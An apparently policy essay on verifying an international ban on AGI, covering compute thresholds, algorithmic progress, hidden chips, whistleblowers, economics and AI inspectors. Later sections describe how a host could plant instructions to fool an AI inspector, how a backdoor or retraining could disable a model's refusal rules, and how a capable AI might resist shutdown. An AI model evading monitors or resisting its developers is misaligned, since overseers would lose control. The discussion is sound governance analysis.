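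Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would test how much secret information inspectors could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other information. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers it still conjecture whether the same could be done against a hostile government.

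Harack is more hopeful. A human inspector will remember other things they see in the room, whereas a program can report one agreed fact and keep nothing. Both governments can also read the program in full before it runs. UN inspectors in Iraq could offer Saddam Hussein no such assurance. But reading a program does not prove that the computer is running it faithfully, which is why much of the research is about hardware that neither side has to take on trust.

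Daley's argument applies best to rich data that a rival can store, such as power recordings or detailed logs. It is weaker where inspectors receive only a yes or a no, because no future AI can extract more than one bit of information from that answer. A thousand such answers could reveal something about a laboratory's schedule, but not the weights of a large model, which take up trillions of bits. If engineers can make the hardware trustworthy, weights and algorithms are probably easier to protect than Daley's argument suggests.

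Military sites would be harder to check, because a government would be reluctant to keep records of its intelligence work for a rival to sample, even in a sealed facility. But exempting military sites would make them the obvious place to cheat. Slow cables might be the best compromise, because inspectors would still have to enter the building but would not need records of what the chips had run.

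Timing makes this harder. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for verifying a complete nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long. He wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to start short rounds of joint testing now, before negotiating positions harden. In the meantime, inspectors could visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that physical access could often make up for technology that isn't ready. But relying more on access would expose more secrets. Governments that wanted an agreement soon without that exposure could switch off most of their large clusters and let inspectors confirm that the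 chips had no power, but they would lose the permitted AI those chips had been running.

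## How long would limits on computing power keep working?

The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, close to the 8 kilograms that the IAEA today treats as an amount that could be enough for a bomb. Skilled designers can use somewhat less, but physics sets a minimum, so inspectors have been looking for much the same amount for decades.

AI has no known minimum of this kind. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen for as long as anyone has measured it, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues see plenty of room for more, since today's models need far more data to learn than a person does. A compute threshold will therefore weaken over time even if everybody obeys it. This is probably the biggest difference between AGI and nuclear weapons.

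### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly factor was about four, and a study of the falling price of open models found a factor of about three after allowing for cheaper hardware.

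Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about six times a year. They used scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To measure k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. They found k to be about 0.17 and Δb about 0.30, which gives a factor of about six.

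The weak point is k, the yearly rate of progress, which could be measured in only three families of four models each. The estimate was 4, 5 or 20 times a year, depending on the family, and statistical error widened the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, looked for the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels by a given date. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median capability level. The average, weighted by his own judgement, was a factor of nearly 60 a year.

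Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. But the method used to estimate the rate of catch-up is fragile. A critic commenting on the full post pointed out that the rates for individual capability levels varied enormously. In the published results, they run from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models use less compute in training partly because they use more when they run. Scher expected the compute needed for a given level to fall 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic forecast a drop of about 13-fold for one level, so the two disagreed less about the rate than about how much could be concluded from the data.

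Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who had built one of the statistical models, concedes that the model wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Computing requirements are clearly falling, but how fast remains uncertain.

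### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the capability will fit under the limit after ln 100 / ln r years.

| Fall in compute per year | What the estimate covers | Time until the capability fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years |
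| 6 times | Frontier models, with a range of 1 to 50 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Best guess for all stages of training | 2 years |
| 16 to 60 times | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

The fastest rates apply only to capabilities that already exist when the agreement begins. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and Epoch AI notes that it does not produce capabilities beyond those developers have already reached. If the ban worked, nobody would be training stronger models. A secret project could quickly match the best models from before the ban, but its progress would then probably fall closer to the slower rates.

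The starting figure matters as much as the rate of improvement, and nobody knows how much computing power AGI would take with today's methods. If it would take 10^28 FLOP and methods become three times more efficient each year, the limit would last about eight years rather than four. If it would take 10^25 FLOP, the limit would last about two years.

The number of chips that inspectors must find shrinks at the same rate. If it falls threefold each year, a system that 965 H100s can now train in a month would need about 320 after one year, 110 after two and 12 after four. In less than four years, it would fit within the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. The nuclear equivalent would be the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium falling to about 100 grams in four years. Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.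 They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Would the ban slow the progress that undermines it?

All these rates come from years in which companies were training ever larger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this growth in size may explain most of the measured progress. Their experiments compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Nearly all of it comes from the transformer and a later discovery about how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data.

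If this is right, a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress, because ideas that help only in larger runs would stop producing new gains. Researchers would also have trouble telling which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. If a cap slowed algorithmic progress to a 1.5-fold gain a year (an invented figure), a hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years.

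There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is extrapolated across five powers of ten. They also did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also let developers use every idea that works below that limit.

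Discoveries may not need much compute. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which the draft would require approval, so the cap alone would not have prevented the most important discovery of the period.

Frontier models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they estimate a gain of about 0.3 points a year, though it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A cap by itself might therefore cut the speed of progress by about half. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects that limiting compute would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

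### Gains after pre-training

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. The transformer brought a gain equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A more recent jump came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps and often do better when they run for longer. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI. A jump of that size would reduce a hundredfold margin to tenfold.

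Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But they are cautious about their test for such accelerations because it often gave false alarms on simulated data.

The draft's limits cover reinforcement learning but not running a model for longer, which leaves its weights unchanged. An operator in a monitored data centre could therefore legally run an old model for much longer on each problem. Expense would limit this, because the operator would have to pay for the extra compute every time, whereas the benefits of a better training method carry over to every later use. The greater worry is that existing models might help to discover more efficient algorithms. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that models were not obviously capable enough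 to make a substantial difference. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the limit on training would not prevent the use of models that had since become capable enough.

### Training across many sites

A cheat could also split a forbidden run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Companies that can legally build one enormous data centre have little reason to do this, so their current practice is weak evidence of what a cheat could do.

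At the draft's limit, sixty small rooms with 16 H100s each would together hold almost exactly the number of chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The draft forbids combining small clusters in this way, and it counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. These rules would work well against ordinary training methods, which need fast connections, but less well against methods that exchange data only occasionally.

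Such methods already exist. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the draft's limit. This is fairly weak evidence about much larger runs, since computers training bigger models have to exchange more data. But breaking the limit would not require a much larger run, and the run required would shrink each year as algorithms improved.

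### Published weights and old chips

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it, so a treaty could not take away the capabilities of the best open models available when it was signed. Finke assumes, based on recent trends, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the best models anyone can download may be only roughly that far behind the frontier. If governments waited a year to sign, the models that stayed available would be considerably more capable.

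Open weights also make the limit on new training easier to get round. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model, and a developer can use that model's answers to train a smaller one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a language model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. Neither method helps much in building a model far more capable than the original, but they mean that the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would soon stop protecting anyone from capabilities that already existed.

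Chips that inspectors haven't found become more useful in the same way. If the computing power required fell threefold each year, the million or so untraced chips could make about a thousand dangerous clusters now and about 9,000 equally dangerous ones in two years. Old chips wear out, and Scher and colleagues put their usual working life at only a few years. But even if a fifth of the hidden chips failed every year, the rest could do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could a year earlier.

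### What it would cost to keep up

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Officials would also get some warning by testing models from the permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would show how much more capability developers were getting from the same compute.

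Lowering the limit to match progress would extend the ban further into ordinary computing each year. If progress is threefold each year, the limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP, which is within reach of a small laboratory, in just over four years. Scher and colleagues say that models of this size have so far appeared harmless, which is why their draft leaves smaller runs alone. A government would be asking universities and small companies to give up work they had been promised they could continue.

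If limits on research slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, officials could lower the threshold much less often. But states would have to watch researchers and suppress useful discoveries, including ones that would make permitted AI cheaper. The draft would also restrict work on more efficient chips, so data centres would go on using more electricity than they needed to. Progress from data would be particularly hard to restrict, because companies spend billions of dollars on writing, filtering and labelling training data, and much of that work looks more like publishing than like research on algorithms.

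States could also control chip production. The draft would let the American and Chinese governments cap the number of new AI chips each year, with enough to replace old ones and allow some growth. A stricter agreement could close the factories and destroy existing chips. Scher and colleagues think a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, but the world would lose the medical, scientific and commercial uses of those chips. A production cap is less drastic, but even a fixed stock of chips would become more capable as algorithms improved. The cap would help the other measures last longer but could not replace them.

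### How treaties update their lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check. Members can change a schedule fairly quickly if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days, but they made no change for 22 years. In November 2019, 20 months after the poisoning in Salisbury, they added the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. The delay did limited harm because the convention's general purpose criterion already covered these agents. A general ban on AGI would be a less effective backup because inspectors have no laboratory test for AGI.

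Drug control has had to move faster. The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes each year on new substances, following advice from the World Health Organization. Chemists get round the lists by slightly altering banned molecules, and governments have reported more than a thousand new drugs since 2009. Some countries have responded by banning whole families of drugs, as China did in 2019 with substances related to fentanyl. American law also allows an emergency ban of two years while officials assess a new drug, compared with 30 days in the draft.

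These systems add new items to a list, and the old entries remain as useful as before because a chemical like sarin does not become deadlier each year. A compute threshold becomes less useful if officials leave it unchanged, so a veto over changes would keep a chemical treaty as strict as before but loosen an AGI agreement. Negotiators could reverse this by writing in a yearly reduction that would go ahead unless both governments agreed to stop it. But they would have to choose a rate, and the estimates run from almost nothing to 50 times a year or more. Too low a rate would give false assurance, and too high a rate would soon ban harmless work.

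Governments would also face pressure to raise the limit. Finke imagines them doing so in steps as AI becomes safer, and expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions the agreement sets. The arms and environmental treaties Finke surveyed offer little guidance, because they mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave and do not specify when the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, leaving the threshold unchanged for five years would have the same effect as raising it more than 200-fold.

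## What changes if AGI can do human work?

Lowering the compute threshold every year would keep a growing amount of useful AI out of the economy. How much states would lose depends largely on how much human work AGI could do. AGI that replaced staff could also make a secret project easier to hide, because fewer people would know about it and might reveal it.

### What states would give up

A country can give up nerve gas without losing anything its farms or factories need. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also lost little civilian benefit. In return for giving up the bomb, they kept the right to nuclear power and could expect help developing it. The treaty also promised them a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which American engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. That idea never worked out, so members lost nothing by not having the explosives themselves.

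An AGI ban could not offer the same exchange of civilian benefits for restraint, because those benefits would come from the forbidden technology itself. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The access might appeal to a country with few data centres, but the United States and China have plenty of their own.

Economists disagree widely about how large the benefits of AGI would be. The case for very fast growth depends on a feedback loop. If machines can do any job, an economy can add workers by making more machines, and if the machines also do research, technology improves faster too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several models of this kind. In one, by Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, which would multiply it by five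 in a decade. Mathrubhumi reports that Anthropic's economists have described an extreme scenario for 2030 in which American GDP grows by 15% a year.

At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by a total of 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). He estimated which tasks AI can do, how many of them firms will find worth automating, and how much money that will save. His figure is for near-term AI, so it doesn't contradict the models of full automation and is only weak evidence about AGI.

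A sceptical argument that does apply to AGI concerns "weak links", the tasks that hold up all the others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which growth stays slow because people still do some essential tasks and improve at them slowly. A simple formula shows the effect:

Y = 1 / [a/x + (1 − a)/h]

Here Y is total output, a is the share of tasks that machines do, x is how much machines produce at their tasks, and h is how much people produce at theirs. At the start, x, h and Y are all 1. If machines do half the tasks and become infinitely productive, output only doubles. If they do 80% of the tasks, output rises to five times its starting level, and if they do 95%, to 20 times.

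This argument lowers the expected gain from any AI that leaves people with essential work, but it also implies that automating the last few tasks would bring the largest gains. The ability to do those tasks is the main difference between AGI and the AI that a ban would permit. Economists who stress weak links therefore have some reason to think that a ban would give up large economic gains. AGI would still leave physical work to people until robots improved, which might hold growth back for years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a model in which runaway growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

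Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists what would happen if, by 2030, AI could do nearly everything better than people, including running companies and doing industrial work with robots. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. That difference would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

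Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% a year or more, because none has done so. Past growth is a reasonable starting point for most technologies, but it is weaker evidence about one that could do almost any job. The economists also gave reasons that would apply even to AGI, such as the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the possibility that people would leave the workforce.

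Experts may keep disagreeing about AI's effect on economic growth even as AI improves. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from the same AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Two governments could therefore agree about how soon AGI was coming and still disagree about what they would lose by not developing it.

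### How much current AI already provides

A ban that left existing models in use would keep some of the benefit of AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) examined 100,000 conversations with its model Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average, and that its help cut the time by about 80%. If such savings spread through the economy, models of that generation could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. A post on Gend's company blog, *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, reports that Anthropic later reduced the figure to about 1 point to allow for tasks the model gets wrong.

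Even the lower figure equals the extra growth that economists expected from far more capable AI. The two are not fully comparable, because Anthropic measured labour productivity without accounting for how quickly firms would adopt its models, while the economists allowed for slow adoption. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the models. But if its estimate is roughly right, either current AI could already provide a large part of the gain, or the economists expect too little from AGI.

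Much of the gain from existing models would arrive after a ban began. Firms often have to reorganise work and retrain staff before a new technology raises output, as happened with electricity and computers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls this a "productivity J-curve", in which costs come before measured gains.

On moderate forecasts, then, states could keep a good part of the benefit under a ban on AGI. On the fastest forecasts they would lose nearly all of it, since growth of 1.8% a year for a decade makes an economy about 20% more productive, while 18% a year makes it about 420% more productive. A government that expects growth that fast is unlikely to settle for the AI that a ban would still allow.

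A temporary ban would postpone these benefits, so its cost depends on how long it lasts. If AGI added one percentage point to annual growth, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been by then. Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose might last for decades. Few governments have accepted a loss of that size for an arms agreement, although some have spent comparable shares of national income on weapons.

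### How many people would know

A secret AGI project needs people who understand what it is doing, and any of them might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find hidden projects. How well they work depends partly on how many people know the secret. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people does so that year is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 99% for a project of 5,000 people, 39% for 500 and 5% for 50.

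The chance that a worker will defect varies far more than the size of the workforce. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from it, reached Britain in 1989. If it employed 30,000 people on average, that was one such defection in about 450,000 person-years. Most staff knew only their own part of the programme, and they could rarely leave the country. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, but the programme continued for several more years.

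Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, photographed the inside of the plant and gave his account to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. By then Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost twenty years. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents about the programmes.

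Defectors can also mislead. An Iraqi engineer known as "Curveball" falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he later admitted he had made it up. An agency that hears of a secret AI project will therefore want other evidence before it accuses anyone. If the training run lasts only a month, investigators may not have time to gather that evidence.

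Better protection might persuade more people to speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly sampled cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 87% had apparently acted for moral reasons. Only 13% reported anonymously, and 13% received death threats. The sample excludes people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an employee is to speak up. But it suggests that some people will take great risks to report something they think is wrong, and many AI researchers think AGI might be extremely dangerous.

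Paying whistleblowers can also help expose secret projects. American financial regulators give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties they collect and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The paper also proposes sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a secret project. A cheating government would then have trouble hiring strangers, although it could still recruit people it already employed and trusted.

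A ban would also change who did the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so this would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. Most researchers who feared AGI would presumably have stopped, so those who remained would be less likely than the average researcher to report the work.

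### When AI does the research

AI could further reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, already play a crucial role in AI engineering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that people still mattered in mid-2026 but expects the balance to shift substantially within several years. A secret project needs both experts and computing power until AI can do the research, after which computing power may be enough.

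Such a project could make some progress with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study in which about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft agreement lets anyone keep twice that many without monitoring. Running AI researchers and testing their ideas at full scale would each take more chips. How much a shortage of chips would slow automated research is still disputed.

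Someone would still have to buy the chips, connect the power and repair the machines. But the electricians and technicians in an ordinary data centre don't know what their customers are computing, and a government could tell them that the site was for weather forecasting. The number of people who knew about the project might fall to a few dozen. By the earlier arithmetic, 50 people would have about a 22% chance of exposing it in five years, and ten people about a 5% chance. This loss of potential informants is probably the most serious harm that labour-replacing AI would do to verification, because intelligence agencies have often relied on people where satellites and inspectors failed.

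But automation would make declared laboratories easier to monitor. Software can record every instruction given to an AI that does research and every experiment it runs. Recording human scientists this closely would be far more intrusive and would raise stronger legal objections. Inspectors could also require chips at monitored sites to run only approved models, though people have repeatedly broken the closest precedent, the copy protection on films and music.

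Developers might also train AI systems to refuse forbidden work, which would partly make up for the loss of human whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that governments agree on rules of behaviour for their models, including one against helping anyone break a treaty. In 2024 it estimated that this could take between one and 100 years. A government with a model's weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, or build in a password that switched the rule off. The rule would also have to change whenever the parties amended the treaty, unlike a simple rule against making biological weapons.

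A country would struggle to gain most of AGI's economic benefits in secret. If it put millions of artificial workers into its companies, output would rise without a matching rise in employment, and foreigners would notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching financial data, trade and robot production for signs of this. A country could avoid these signs by using AGI only for weapons or further AI research, but it would then give up the growth that made AGI attractive. AGI's ability to replace workers may therefore be a stronger reason to refuse a ban than to break one secretly.

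### AI as an inspector

The same abilities that shrink a secret project could also help inspectors. Human inspectors who see a laboratory's code learn its secrets, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets are out of date. An AI inspector could read the code and training records inside the laboratory and report only whether the work was permitted. The host would then erase that copy of the inspector and everything it had read.

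The host can protect its secrets without understanding the inspector program. It can control the only cable leading out, allow a single word through, and wipe the machine afterwards, so even a program designed to spy could reveal very little. The physical and cryptographic checks already proposed for data centres would help confirm that the cable and the erasure worked as claimed.

The other government would find it much harder to trust the AI inspector's answer. It would need to know that the host was running the agreed program and had given it all the relevant records, and that the program could not be fooled. A host could hide instructions in the files telling the inspector to ignore a violation, much as users "jailbreak" chatbots today to get forbidden answers. Either government might also have trained a hidden weakness into the inspector before handing it over. Nobody can yet read a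 large model's weights the way engineers can read an ordinary program line by line.

Trust and secrecy also conflict in the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a filter that checks everything users ask a model and everything the model answers. The paper recommends hiding how the filter works from the monitored country, which could otherwise learn how to get past it. But a country that cannot examine the filter has less reason to accept an accusation based on it. A multinational committee could review suspicious cases on computers with no outside connection, but its members would then see some of the secrets the filter was meant to protect.

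Such a filter need not be very accurate, because forbidden research would take many requests. If the filter had only a 1% chance of catching each request, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one out of 500 requests. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a disguise that works once may work every time. False alarms could also be a nuisance. At a site handling a billion requests a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a million would send the committee a thousand innocent cases daily.

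Each government could use its own AI to analyse evidence, so governments would not have to agree on a common inspector or trust each other's systems. The AI could search years of surveillance video from data centres, compare shipping records, or direct drones that follow lithography machines to their destinations. The results would be less useful for persuading anyone else, since a rival could dismiss an accusation that depended on a secret American or Chinese model.

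Rendall and colleagues mention the more ambitious possibility that AGI might let states make binding commitments. For example, a government could put an AI system in charge of cutting off chip exports to any country that broke the agreement, and give up its own power to intervene. Countries tempted to cheat could then no longer hope that the government would back down. The Soviet "dead hand", a partly automatic system for launching nuclear weapons after an attack, was a crude forerunner. But other states would have to be sure that the system had no hidden override, and it could punish an innocent country by mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would also make threats more credible, so states could use them for coercion as well as cooperation.

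### Using AI to police a ban on AI

These tools could help states agree to a ban on AGI only if they work without it, and some clearly do. Companies already classify text and review code with models that existing agreements would permit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that AI could do useful inspection work of this kind within one to four years. It also warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

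The difficulty is greatest when an AI inspector has to recognise forbidden research. A model that can tell whether unfamiliar code contains an important new training method needs enough expertise in AI research that it might be able to do some itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers preventing the development of such models, for instance by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. A good code inspector would probably break both limits, so the agreement would have to exempt it and require its weights to be guarded as closely as nuclear material.

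They could do this with one of the strongest existing models, without building anything more capable. But an inspector that was never updated would gradually fall behind if cheats found better methods, and updating it would require the research that the agreement was supposed to stop. AI inspectors therefore look more useful for enforcing limits at declared sites over the next few years than for making a ban last for decades. Binding commitments made by AGI would help even less, because the AGI would have to exist first.

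### Do job fears build support for a ban?

Replacing human labour could also create political support for a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would prevent mass unemployment, so people might back it even if they don't worry about losing control of AI. Chemical and nuclear weapons never threatened so many voters' incomes.

Evidence on whether AI is already destroying jobs is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. As Karger and colleagues recount, a Danish study found a similar fall but could not link it to companies' use of AI. Another researcher found that employment had lagged in exposed industries but wages had not fallen. Young workers may well be worse off already, but nobody can yet say how much of that is due to AI.

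In a 2026 Anthropic survey of nearly 11,000 people, respondents expected both higher productivity and hardship for workers in jobs exposed to AI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They were increasingly concerned about younger people and entry-level work.

People who worry that AGI will take their jobs won't necessarily support a ban, because they can demand other remedies. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee and 48% supported a universal basic income. Economists preferred retraining, which 72% of them supported. Governments could provide all of these without negotiating with China. The survey did not include a ban as an option, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen one. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also argues, according to Fortune, that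 rapid growth would bring in enough tax to help displaced workers, which would give governments a reason to welcome AGI.

The draft agreement would do little for people whose jobs are at risk today, because it would let companies keep using existing models, which may already be replacing young workers. A union that wanted to stop this would do better to seek limits on how employers use AI. It might still favour a ban on AGI to prevent greater job losses later, but the two demands could compete for attention.

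Workers have one good reason to want an international agreement. If a single country restricts automation, its companies may lose business to foreign competitors. Several European states faced this problem with white phosphorus, a cheap match ingredient that destroyed factory workers' jaws. In 1906 they agreed to ban it together so that no country's manufacturers could undercut the others. The ban was easier to accept because manufacturers had a safer substitute that made good matches. Existing AI would be a poorer substitute for AGI, especially if the high-growth forecasts are right.

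Support for an agreement might grow quickly if unemployment rose quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. But AI that could put so many people out of work would probably be close to AGI, and governments would then be weighing voters' anger against the benefits of building AGI, which would look very near.

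## Does the danger of losing control give states their own reason to refrain?

The danger of losing control of AI could affect governments more directly than fear of unemployment, which would reach them through their voters. A government that built a system it couldn't stop would be among the victims, so a leader who believed in this danger would have a selfish reason not to build AGI. This is probably the best argument that AGI would be easier to ban than past weapons, because no earlier ban could rely on such a motive to the same extent.

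### A danger to whoever builds it

*The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay by philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, compares ASI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead harms the enemy, and its owner has to fear only retaliation, whereas an uncontrolled ASI would threaten its maker as well as the rival. Winning the race would therefore only mean being the first to find out whether the danger was real.

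Developers could lose control because they reward an AI system for what it does and cannot see why it does it. Rendall and colleagues explain that many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off, so a very capable system might resist its developers without being hostile to them. Whether this would happen is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

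States can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but with AGI the danger begins when someone builds it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who uses this difference to argue against a ban. He argues that a country that refrained would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an AGI that worked. He is right about retaliation, but the difference also helps a ban, because building AGI is both the dangerous act and the one the ban would forbid.

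Some Manhattan Project physicists had a similar fear in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Calculations showed that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the work went on. Nobody can do such a calculation for ASI. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have each put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

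### Models of the race

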